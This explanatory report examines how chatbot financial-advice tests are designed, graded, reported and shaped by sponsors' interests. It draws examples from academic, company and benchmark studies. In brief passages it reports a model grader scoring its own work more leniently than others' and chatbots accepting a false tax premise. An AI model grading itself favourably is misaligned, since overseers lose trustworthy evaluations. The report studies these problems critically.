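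The researchers published enough for others to re-grade their work. ChatGPT-4o answered $171,727 without showing its working, but the paper includes the inputs. Two spouses each save $30,000 a year for 30 years at 7%, then draw an income for 20 years while the remaining money earns 4%. Counting only one spouse's savings and subtracting the whole $500,000 at the start of retirement, instead of the roughly $228,000 that would grow into it, gives exactly $171,727. ChatGPT therefore probably made both mistakes, and a rubric could mark them separately.

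Readers can also use the published answers to question some of the conclusions. As examples of the newer model's fuller advice, Schlosky and Raskie cite its suggestions of funds without sales charges and of custodial accounts for children. ChatGPT-4o made both suggestions only when its prompt included the introduction, which ChatGPT-3.5 never received, so the prompt may explain the difference. The suggestion of 529 plans is better evidence that the model improved, because ChatGPT-4o made it even when it received the case alone.

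Some apparent effects of the prompt could equally be chance. ChatGPT-4o told the lottery winner to keep $50,000 for emergencies when given the case alone and $25,000 when also given the introduction, because it used 6 to 12 months of expenses the first time and 3 to 6 the second. The researchers found the difference noteworthy, but in other cases ChatGPT gave the longer period with the introduction or the shorter one without it. The researchers published one answer for each case and prompt. Several runs of each would have shown how much the advice varied with the same prompt.

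The graders' standard may also have changed. One case concerns James, who has $100,000 in the bank and $10,000 of credit card debt. ChatGPT-3.5 put an emergency fund first, and the graders objected that his savings already served as one. ChatGPT-4o put the debt first, and the graders said that an emergency fund should generally come before debt. An adviser might reconcile the two comments, but graders using a rubric written before the first study would have applied one rule to both models.

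Finally, the seven cases given to ChatGPT-5 were ones ChatGPT-4o had done badly on. A model that answers differently each time would probably do better on its worst cases at a second attempt, so the choice of cases favored ChatGPT-5. This advantage is unlikely to explain the improvement in the retirement calculation, where both of ChatGPT-5's answers were nearly exact.

### When models and tax rules change

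The Illinois findings are now out of date. Schlosky and colleagues report that they accessed ChatGPT-3.5 on 15 April 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, and the paper came out in June. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the same month Schlosky and Raskie submitted their study of ChatGPT-4o. Journals usually take months to review a paper, so a peer-reviewed study of a chatbot will often describe a model that most people no longer use.

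The right answer to a tax question can depend on the date and on where the person lives. The British tax year begins on 6 April and the American one on 1 January, and governments sometimes change rates mid-year. In 2025–26, the saver who empties the £80,000 pension pot would owe nearly £3,000 more tax in Scotland, which sets its own income tax bands, than in England. An answer key should therefore carry a label such as "England, 2025–26 tax year, checked on 1 December 2025".

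Researchers who re-grade old answers need the original answer key, because an answer that was right in 2025 shouldn't be marked wrong because a threshold changed in 2026. If they re-run the test today, they need a new key, or they will mark up-to-date answers wrong. To tell whether chatbots have improved, they can include some questions whose answers don't depend on annual rules, such as the retirement calculation.

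### Old results in new articles

Journalists often report old tests without making their age clear. SlashGear's *Why You Should Think Twice About Asking ChatGPT For Financial Advice*, which was online by November 2025, reported that three chatbots had answered most of a set of financial questions wrong. This appears to be Smith's test of May 2024, because the journal and the models (ChatGPT 3.5, Bing and Bard) match. SlashGear named the versions and noted that Bard had become Gemini, but it didn't date the test. It also mentioned ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users without explaining that OpenAI had since replaced the ChatGPT model tested.

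Its warning about arithmetic was probably the most outdated part, since ChatGPT improved most at calculation in the Illinois studies. Its advice to be careful may still have been right, because problems with tax and priorities persisted. Nobody can tell which parts of an old result still hold without running the test again. An article can at least report the month of the test and whether the model is still available.

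Summaries of a study can also misreport its configuration. In the Illinois re-examination, one case concerned a salesman who had secretly overcharged customers. ChatGPT-4o stated clearly that this was illegal when given the case alone, but when the introduction was included, it replied only that it "could be considered embezzlement". Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026), an article from Raskie's business school, attributed the clear answer to ChatGPT-3.5 and the vague one to the newer model, which made an effect of the prompt look like a decline between versions.

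The article also quotes the introduction as calling the adviser "empathetic", while the paper prints "emphatic". It matters which word the researchers typed, because the study found that ChatGPT's compassion seemed false, though ChatGPT may well have understood either word. An automatically saved transcript would show which one they used.

### Keeping questions out of the training data

Publishing every question can make the test less reliable for later models. Developers train models on text from the web, so a later model may have read the questions and the answer key. Its score would then rise even if its advice to real savers was no better. A chatbot with web search could find the key while composing its answer, even without retraining.

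If researchers keep all their questions secret, however, nobody else can judge whether the questions were fair. As a compromise, they can publish a random sample and hold back the rest. Suppose a study publishes 50 of its 200 questions, and a year later a new model gets 80% of the public ones right but only 62% of the hidden ones. The 95% confidence interval for this 18-point gap is about 4 to 32 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the model has probably seen the public questions. This inference requires a random split, because otherwise the public questions might be easier.

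The researchers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When they release the questions, anyone can use the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. Hidden questions still reach the developer each time someone puts them to the model, and some companies train on conversations from their consumer apps. Researchers should opt out of training where they can, and report that they did.

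An independent auditor can check material that the public can't see, such as a question set that a company considers a trade secret. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor would receive all the questions, raw answers and rubrics, and re-grade a random sample without seeing the original marks. The agreement should let the auditor publish the result whatever it is.

Financial tests have an advantage here because changes in the tax rules give researchers a natural date for releasing old questions. Once the 2025–26 tax year is over, they can publish everything from that year's test and write new questions with new figures. Other teams can then re-grade the answers from the full record, and memorising the old answer key will help a model little on new questions where the rules have changed.

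## How can a sponsor's interest shape the result?

Even if a company publishes every question, answer and mark from a chatbot test, outsiders won't see the questions it decided not to ask or the earlier tests it didn't publish. They have to judge how likely those decisions were to favour the company, which depends partly on what it had to gain.

### Who gains from which result

| Who publishes the study | Result that would help them | Why |
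|---|---|---|
| Firms that sell AI to financial advisers | General chatbots look poor, specialist tools look good | Advisers are their customers |
| Advice firms and adviser-matching sites | Chatbots look poor | They earn money when people want a human adviser |
| Comparison sites and money publishers | Chatbots look poor | They lose visitors when people ask a chatbot instead |
| AI developers | Chatbots look good | They want more users and subscribers |
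| Firms with AI budgeting or investing products | AI looks good, especially theirs | Public trust in AI brings them customers |
| Professional bodies | Chatbots look poor | Their members compete with chatbots |
| Consumer campaigners | Chatbots look risky | A clear danger attracts press coverage and supports calls for regulation |
| Academics | A clear or surprising result, either way | It is easier to publish, and may support a view they already hold |

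Saturn belongs in the first row, so it would gain from a test in which chatbots did badly but not from one that put people off AI altogether. Which? is a campaigner that also sells its own consumer advice. The interest of Scale AI, the data company behind *PRBench*, is harder to see. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the company ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere, both of which are its customers.

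A sponsor's interest doesn't determine the result. The publication Money offers the kind of guidance that chatbots could replace, yet its staff gave them grades of B+ and B−.

### Tilting a result without false data

Each choice in the table below could have an honest reason. A firm could test free chatbots because most people use them, or paid ones because they show what the technology can do.

| Choice | Makes chatbots look worse | Makes chatbots look better |
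|---|---|---|
| Questions | Recent rule changes, missing facts | Definitions and settled rules |
| Models | Old or free versions without web search | The newest paid versions with web search |
| Pass mark | All-pass grading on a long rubric | Partial credit |
| Baseline | None, or a firm's best planners | People with no help at all |
| Results reported | The worst chatbot or topic | The best chatbot or topic |
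| Headline | "Wrong" for any incomplete answer | "Accurate" for any answer without a false statement |

Small choices add up if they all push the result in the same direction. Suppose neutral choices would give an error rate of 30%, and each of four decisions can move it by 5 percentage points in either direction. One firm could report 50% and another 10%, even though each graded every answer by its own stated rules.

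People can make these choices without meaning to mislead anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested many plausible instructions on embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search it. Most of the scores that developers had reported were above the median score for those instructions. A developer may have reported the score from the wording that worked best during development.

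Sponsors can also influence results by choosing which researchers to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and then don't interfere with their work. An advice firm, for example, could fund an academic who has always favoured all-pass grading.

The sponsor's last choice is whether to publish. Imagine that 20 firms each ask a chatbot 50 different questions, and that its true error rate is 30%. Each firm publishes only if it finds an error rate of at least 40%, because a lower figure wouldn't make a good press release. By chance, about 8.5% of such tests will reach 40%, so one or two firms will publish, with an average error rate of about 42%. Every published figure will be too high, even though no firm altered its results.

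AI developers have also influenced results by choosing which scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each answered a separate random set of 100 questions, with a 50% chance of getting any question right, the best score would average about 60%.

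Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### The evidence from medicine

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with others. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000. Two assessors selected the Cochrane review's papers, and the team pooled the comparisons as risk ratios, where 1 means sponsorship made no difference.

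| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did too. The figure for harms is too imprecise to support any conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

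Standard measures of quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients, following them up and reporting the planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). According to the University of Sydney (2017), the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, and her colleagues say that sponsors can influence results through how the question is framed and how the study is designed, among other ways. A trial can follow its protocol perfectly and still compare a new drug with a weak alternative, and a careful chatbot study can likewise use questions that suit its sponsor.

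In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Part of the difference might not be bias, because companies choose which trials to fund and have good reason to choose trials of drugs they expect to work. Both shares are very high, probably in part because successful treatments get cited more.

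Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger benefits. A meta-analysis of animal experiments on statins, a type of cholesterol drug, found larger benefits in the studies without industry money (*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*). Even so, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 others. This is a good reason to read a company's numbers before its summary, as is Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies agree less often with their own results.

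The general lesson applies to chatbot studies, but the size of the effect does not. The ratio of 1.27 measures how often studies reach a favourable result, not how much they exaggerate it, and Cochrane could not pool the papers on the size of the exaggeration. Dividing a company's 57% error rate by 1.27 therefore would not correct it.

A sponsor's interest could have a larger effect on chatbot studies, because the tests are cheap and a firm that dislikes one result can quietly run another. But the low cost also makes it easy for rivals and academics to repeat a test if the firm has published its questions, and that possibility may keep some firms honest.

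### The evidence from AI evaluations

There is less evidence about AI tests themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which outsiders often measured substantially lower scores than developers had reported for the same models. Some of that gap may exist because developers know how to get the best out of their own models, but the public, like the outside testers, will not prompt them that way.

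*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a test. For these pairs, the developers' reports gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' reports gave only about 17% of them. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of these differences will be due to chance, and they don't show which side was wrong, but they do show that relying on a single source is risky.

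Developers also rarely invite outsiders in. In *The novelty exposed* (2026), only 8 of 40 technical reports on new models included any third-party evaluation.

*SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software versions, found no significant advantage for models on questions written by their own developer's model. Google's Gemini even did worse on its own questions, getting 70% right compared with 84% on those from other companies' models. But the test had only 60 questions from each company, so it could easily have missed an advantage of several points.

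Grading may be the greater risk. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three model graders but graded its own work much more leniently. This extra leniency was about twice the gap between first and second place in the ranking. Grok 4.5 showed almost no bias towards its own work.

Studies of medical AI have compared industry-funded tests with others, with mixed results. According to *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, software found 94% of fractures in industry-funded studies and 89% in others. But it correctly cleared 86% of people without a fracture in the funded studies, compared with 90% in the others. The comparison included only four funded studies, and the ranges overlap. A company that reported only the share of fractures found would appear to have the better product.

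### What a sponsor should disclose

Medicine and opinion polling have rules that a chatbot study could borrow. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets out its rules for authors in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, revised its *Disclosure Standards* in June 2026. Together they suggest the following list:

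- **Who paid.** AAPOR requires the names of the sponsor, whoever did the research and, if different, the original source of the money.
- **Who wrote and graded the questions.** ICMJE asks what part the sponsor played in the design, data collection, analysis and writing. A chatbot study should name the employers of the people who wrote the rubric and marked the answers.
- **What the sponsor sells.** A reader needs to know whether the product competes with the chatbots in the test or depends on them.
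- **What the sponsor launched or lobbied for at the time.** ICMJE's general rule covers any activity that might bias the work or seem to. A product announced in the same week as the study, or a call for new regulation in the same press release, clearly qualifies.
- **Who controlled publication.** ICMJE asks for any restrictions on submitting the work and for an account of who had access to the data. A company should add whether it ran other tests that it hasn't published.

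ICMJE also recognises interests that don't involve money, such as personal rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs. An economist who has argued for years that people need simple financial rules has a stake in whether chatbots give such rules, and should disclose it.

AAPOR advises firms that want to post a few striking results without their methods, "don't make the results publicly available". AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) also requires researchers to correct factual distortions of their data by sponsors or clients, in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the distortion appeared. If a sponsor turned "43% of answers met every point" into "chatbots give dangerous advice 57% of the time", its researchers would have to say publicly that this was wrong.

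*IBIB* (2026), a test of AI systems for businesses, shows that a company can disclose its interests well. It states that everyone who wrote it works for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and that the company paid the $245.99 it cost to run the models. It also acknowledges that readers can't check a private set of questions.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test on which other models had managed less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had funded the test. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Its contract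 required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. Epoch could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. None of this proves that OpenAI used the solutions to improve its score, but readers in December 2024 did not know enough to consider that possibility.

### What disclosure can't do

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised survey of economists and the American public. Learning of a conflict of interest reduced their trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average. The paper estimates that people value a conflicted paper at 61% of an otherwise identical one without a conflict. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Infographic Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* (2025), trust fell by about half when a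 company that supplied data had the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the paper stated that the company had waived that right.

In practice, researchers also seem to discount work by authors with conflicts of interest. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that after a new journal policy led medical authors to disclose a conflict, citations to their earlier articles fell.

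But a disclosure doesn't show how large the bias is, so readers may discount a careful study too much and a biased one too little. Many readers never see the disclosure. A news story, for example, may quote the error rate and leave out what the company sells. Disclosures are also often too vague to use. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that, of 95 statin trials that declared industry funding, only 20 explained the sponsor's role.

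Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes an experiment in which participants advised clients on the value of jars of coins and gained if the clients overestimated a particular jar. They argue that mandatory disclosure can aggravate such a conflict, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients and have a reputation to protect. One possible reason disclosure can backfire is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing an interest, while clients don't discount the advice enough. Companies that publish research aren't in quite the same position as advisers in a laboratory, but a disclosure at the bottom of a press release still doesn't show that the sponsor has dealt with the problem.

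### Stronger safeguards

A sponsor can give up some control over the study by handing the raw answers to graders it doesn't employ and paying them the same whatever they find. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that a group of independent evaluators has proposed for access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should stand aside. If the sponsor wrote the questions and the rubric, independent grading is only a partial remedy, because honest graders will still apply a standard tilted in the sponsor's favor.

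Researchers should also have a contractual right to publish, whatever the result. ICMJE tells authors to avoid agreements that limit their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish it. ICMJE (2026) added in January that research agreements should expressly guarantee this access. The contract also needs to let researchers disclose who funded the work. Epoch was free to publish any model's score on FrontierMath, but not to reveal who had paid for the test.

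Preregistering every test would also let outsiders notice when a result is missing. Singh and colleagues similarly want Chatbot Arena to keep every submitted model's score public and to limit how many versions a developer can test in private.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. That would keep any one company from choosing its own assessor, but all the contributors would still benefit if AI looked good. For financial advice, a joint test by an AI developer and an advice firm might be better. They would agree on the questions, rubric and headline measure before seeing any answers, and each would have a reason to object to choices that favoured the other.

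### How much to discount a sponsored study

Sponsored work can be sound, and rejecting a finding only because of who paid for it is a mistake known as the genetic fallacy. Companies also have chat logs, money and expertise that academics often lack. If a firm that sells human advice publishes a chatbot's answer that quotes an abolished tax rate, the error is real even though the firm has an interest in reporting it.

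*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom work at Cohere, an AI developer that competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose that Cohere had submitted its own models to the ranking and that they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. Their stake is a reason to check their analysis, but it isn't evidence that Meta tested fewer than the 27 versions they reported.

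The sponsor's identity matters for the parts of a study that nobody can check. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that chatbots are often wrong or seldom wrong about pensions. If an independent team that gets the right answer 80% of the time reports "often wrong", the reader should be 80% confident in that result. Now suppose the report comes from a firm that benefits when chatbots look bad. The firm would report "often wrong" 95% of the time if that were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false. The reader's confidence should then rise only to about 61% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)). If the same firm reports "seldom wrong", the reader should be about 89% confident in that result (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05)), more than if the independent team had reported it, because the firm stood to gain from the opposite result.

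These probabilities are invented, but the method works for any sponsor. The reader should first find the choices that helped the sponsor, such as a strict pass rule or an old model, then recalculate the result without them if the published data allow it. If the result still holds, the sponsor's interest matters much less. If the company has published only a headline figure, its interest deserves a lot of weight because the reader has little other evidence.

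## How do company tests of AI financial advice measure up?

Investing in the Web, a website that compares brokers, asked ChatGPT's search tool 100 questions about money in November 2024. The site rated 65 answers correct, 29 incomplete or misleading, and 6 incorrect. *ChatGPT Search Fails in 35% of Finance-Related Queries* (Vitali, 2025) lists every question with a verdict and a comment, so anyone can recalculate the result.

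### Six wrong answers or 35

The 35% in the headline is the sum of the last two categories. If the questions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that figure would run from about 26% to 45%. For the 6% marked incorrect, the interval would be about 3% to 12%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the decision about what counts as a failure affected the failure rate much more than chance did. With half marks for the incomplete answers, ChatGPT would have scored 79.5%.

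Many of the 29 faults were mild. Only three comments describe a figure in the answer as wrong or too low. Most of the others concern omissions, emphasis or the wrong country. ChatGPT described the risks of futures trading accurately, but Vitali wanted an example, such as the percentage of investors who lose money. The answers about currency and options trading lost marks for similar reasons. Another answer recommended a common rule for dividing up income, but Vitali would have preferred it to encourage people to save whatever they can.

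Even some of the six "incorrect" verdicts are debatable. Four of the answers gave outdated or inaccurate figures for Swedish pensions or brokers' interest rates. But Vitali calls the fifth "generally accurate" apart from its treatment of fees, and says the sixth made "some good suggestions" but faults it for omitting statistics on how hard it is to time the market.

Vitali was searching from Sweden. ChatGPT often recognised this, but two answers lost marks only because it assumed the user lived in the United States. That is a failure for someone in Sweden, but the same answers might have been fine for an American.

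The test's summary doesn't always match its data. Vitali writes that the inaccuracies were "especially notable in areas like taxes and financial aid". Yet nine of the ten answers in the block of tax questions were correct, and the tenth was one of the two that assumed an American user. No question was about financial aid, unless saving for a child's education counts. The list also includes one question twice, so only 99 are distinct.

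This was an in-house test. Vitali, a contributor to the site, wrote the comments in the first person, and a co-founder checked the article. Press coverage called them "industry experts". According to the method note in DIY Investor's *ChatGPT should not be trusted with financial advice*, the testers wiped the chat history between queries, but Vitali writes that ChatGPT often took earlier queries into account. Both could be true if ChatGPT's memory was switched on, but neither account mentions whether it was.

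News reports made the result sound worse. Financial Reporter's headline, *AI responds to 35% of financial queries incorrectly*, counted every incomplete answer as incorrect, though the article gave all three figures. Davis (2025), in *‘Well-Recognized Issues’*, an article for Entrepreneur, added that one in three answers was "hallucinated", though none of Vitali's comments describes an invented fact. Fortune's *80% of millennials and Gen Z who used AI for financial advice* (2025) repeated both claims ten months after the test. Money kept the three categories separate but repeated the claim about taxes and financial aid.

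Other companies have merged their categories in the same way. The website The College Investor tested 100 of Google's AI Overviews on financial topics, and Good Money Guide reports that 43 were inaccurate or misleading. Only 12 of the 43 were completely wrong, such as the answer "Yes" to the question "can you opt out of car insurance?" The other 31 were misleading or left out something important.

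In Britain, the investing website Investing Insiders also asked 100 questions. It rated 56% of the answers correct, 27% misleading and 17% incorrect, and published the results as *Our research reveals AI provides incorrect financial advice half of the time*. The misleading and incorrect answers together make up 44%, which is less than the half claimed in the title.

The page also reports that AI answered 52% of questions on investing and pensions incorrectly. That is 13 of 25 answers, again counting misleading ones, with an interval from about 33% to 70%. On the other 75 questions, 31 answers (41%) were incorrect or misleading. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the test doesn't show that investing and pensions are harder for AI.

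Investing Insiders says it tested "AI tools including ChatGPT and OpenAI", but OpenAI is the company that makes ChatGPT. If several tools each answered 100 questions, there should be several hundred answers, and the page doesn't explain how they became a single set of 100. The page also leaves out who graded the answers, the model versions, the test date and the full list of questions.

The test's examples are more useful than its percentages. One answer gave the state pension as £185.15 a week, a figure that had been out of date since April 2023. Others used American mortgage information even when the testers asked for British figures, which is a more serious fault than guessing the wrong country when the question doesn't name one.

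### When a missing answer gets an F

EncorEstate Plans sells estate planning software to financial advisers. In August 2025, it put 46 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, and its support team graded the answers from A to F. EncorEstate Plans' *Are ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, and Google AI Mode Accurate and Effective* names six financial planners who collaborated on the study. One of them, Daniel Kopp, praises the company's product in a testimonial on the same page.

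The questions came from a good source. InvestmentNews' *AI chatbots were tasked with estate planning queries; here's how they scored* (2025) says they were the ones clients had most often asked the firm's planning team over the past 45 years. EncorEstate Plans' *AI Info* says the company was founded in December 2021, so the 45 years presumably refer to the staff's earlier or combined experience. But the questions came from people who had already reached a planner, and some are quite specialised, such as which states make it hardest to transfer property into a trust.

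Claude got an A or B on 69% of the questions and Perplexity on 63%, a difference of about three questions. ChatGPT got a D or F on 48%, and Google AI Mode on 61%.

The last two figures mostly reflect missing answers rather than bad advice. PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams* explains that an F could mean an incorrect answer or a missing one. Google AI Mode answered only 19 questions, and ChatGPT skipped 17. From these counts, readers can estimate how many bad grades went to actual answers.

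| Chatbot | D or F, out of 46 | Unanswered | D or F among the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 | 17 | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Google AI Mode | 28 | 27 | 1 of 19 (5%) |

The calculation assumes that every unanswered question got an F and that the percentages are shares of all 46 questions. The second assumption is safe for Google, because no whole number of answers out of 19 comes to 61%. But InvestmentNews reported that 61% of Google's responses failed "before it stopped after question 19". Google's chatbot, which had the worst overall result, may have given very few bad answers, although the 19 questions it answered could have been easier than the rest.

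The testers probably entered all 46 questions at once. PLANADVISER reports that two chatbots answered them in order, while ChatGPT and Claude grouped them by theme, which they could do only if they had the whole list. A client with a question about a will wouldn't normally ask 45 others in the same message. Entering the questions together could also explain why some answers were short. ChatGPT might have written a page about restrictions for children who are bad with money if that had been the only question. Instead, it suggested age limits, educational requirements and rules on how they use the funds in two sentences. FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025) reports that this answer got a C.

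EncorEstate Plans reports the missing answers among its main findings, and its team suggested a further study of whether the chatbots could answer every question. The public page doesn't include the rubric or the answers, but they may be in the full study, which is available to anyone who fills in a form with an email address.

### An audit of advice for the very rich

*The Wealth AI Audit* (2026) is a joint study by 5W, an American public relations firm, and Haute Wealth, which specialises in life insurance and related planning for very wealthy families. It covers ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and concludes that their answers are "frequently wrong".

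5W's best example concerns American estate tax. The question is whether to use the tax exemption "before it gets cut in half in 2026". According to 5W, chatbots accept this premise and recommend acting before the deadline. But a law signed in July 2025 cancelled the cut and raised the exemption to $15 million per person. Someone who followed the advice could make large, irrevocable gifts to avoid a tax increase that has been cancelled. 5W cites the law, so readers can check the correction.

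Readers can't check how often chatbots make this mistake. 5W prints one composite answer instead of five transcripts, and writes elsewhere that "most" of the chatbots don't know about the change. It doesn't specify how many questions were asked or how many times. The report describes the grades as 5W's assessment of "publicly documented engine behavior", so it's unclear how much they depend on new tests. It also mentions a 25-point rubric but doesn't include it.

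One of the four grading categories, "boutique visibility," has little to do with accuracy. It measures whether a chatbot recommends small specialist firms, and Haute Wealth is such a firm. 5W sells services to help clients appear in chatbots' answers, including a two-week diagnostic report for $15,000 to $25,000. On the usual four-point scale, with the categories weighted equally, dropping this category would raise every chatbot's overall grade by one step except Perplexity's. Claude's, for example, would go from B− to B. The accuracy grades alone run from B+ to C. According to the text, every chatbot got a D or lower for visibility, but the table lists a C for Perplexity and a D+ for ChatGPT.

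The partners' interests overlap with the rubric in another example. 5W faults chatbots for leaving out risks of premium financing, which means borrowing to pay for a large life insurance policy. The most serious risk is that the lender may demand more collateral. It is fair to mark down advice that omits this, but 5W then praises Haute Wealth's own brief on the subject as one of the few that name every risk.

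5W discloses its prices, calls the work "a communications and visibility analysis" and states that Haute Wealth had no role in the grades. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* (2026) omitted most of these details and called the report an audit.

The same article gave hallucination rates of 20% to 37% for "financial citations", combining figures that 5W had taken from two studies. The 37% was Perplexity's rate in Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*. That study tested how well chatbots cite news articles, so it doesn't show how often they are wrong about estate tax.

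### Tests that make a financial AI product look good

*Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Gulati, Singhania and colleagues, 2026) compared a product called SuperInvesting with GPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude. SuperInvesting came first in four of the five parts of the test, and Perplexity came first in the part on recent information. SuperInvesting averaged 8.96 out of 10 for factual accuracy and 56.65 out of 70 for completeness.

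All 11 authors list The Future University as their affiliation. NexusFi's directory entry *The Future University* describes a business in Chandigarh, India, that offers trading bootcamps. Wellfound's start-up listing *The Future University* classifies it as an education technology company and shows a profile for Akshay Gulati, the name of the paper's first author. Neither page mentions SuperInvesting. The paper doesn't name the product's owner or state whether the authors have any connection with it, so a financial interest is possible but unproven.

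The questions are about Indian shares, not household finances. One is what percentage of the operating profits of Reliance Industries, a large conglomerate, comes from three of its businesses. Specialists in share research wrote the questions, which is appropriate for a claim about investment analysis. The abstract gives the number of questions as "95+", but the introduction gives it as 71.

Gulati and colleagues don't name the graders or say whether they knew which system wrote each answer. The published examples suggest that this could matter. On the Reliance question, Gemini estimated that the three businesses made up about 88% of profits, and SuperInvesting estimated 88–90%. Another question asked for a "weighted fundamental score" out of 100 for an engineering company. The five systems' scores ranged from 60 to SuperInvesting's 87.2. The prompt gives the weights but not how to convert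 each measure into points, so several scores could be defensible.

The scoring rules raise further doubts. Gulati and colleagues define factual accuracy as the share of a system's checkable figures that are correct, and argue that inventing a figure is more dangerous than declining to answer. GPT invented the most figures, while Claude invented few because it often declined. Yet Claude finished last, just below GPT, in the part covering accuracy and hallucination. Refusals scored zero on the relevant measures, which may have lowered Claude's score more than invented figures lowered GPT's.

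The consistency score is 1 minus the variance of the answers to a repeated question, so it depends on whether percentages are entered as whole numbers or decimals. If a system answers 88%, 89% and 90%, and these are entered as 88, 89 and 90, the sample variance is 1 and the score is 0. If they are entered as 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, the variance is 0.0001 and the score is nearly perfect. The researchers may have put all the values on a common scale first, but the formula doesn't include that step.

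The paper argues that the ranking is robust because it is similar across the five parts. But the rankings would also agree if the same graders or the same kind of question favoured SuperInvesting in every part. The paper refers readers to supplementary materials with the questions, rubrics and raw answers. Someone with no stake in the product could use them to grade the answers again without seeing the systems' names.

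Fintool, which makes an AI tool for research on company filings, reported an even larger lead in its own test. Its product answered 98 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 31 for ChatGPT with web search. The questions came from FinanceBench, a public set about company filings, so anyone can repeat the test, but a developer can also use the questions to improve its product beforehand. Fintool's product searches the filings directly, while ChatGPT searched the web, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap.

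Goodfin, an AI platform for private investments, gave up more control over its test. It worked with Srikanth Jagabathula of New York University to test 23 models on a mock version of the final exam for chartered financial analysts, which includes essays. According to PLANADVISER, several general models passed, and Goodfin reported that certified graders had marked the answers. An exam with an established syllabus leaves a company less room to choose flattering questions. It also allows a comparison with people, who have to pass the same kind of exam. But passing it doesn't show that a model would ask a worried saver about debts before recommending an investment.

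### Pearl's lost dollars and its 55%

Pearl.com sells AI answers checked by human experts. It commissioned an outside pollster, Censuswide, to survey 2,000 Americans in 2025, unlike the firms that graded chatbots in-house. In the survey's best-known finding, 19% said they had lost more than $100 because of bad financial advice from AI, including 27% of Gen Z respondents.

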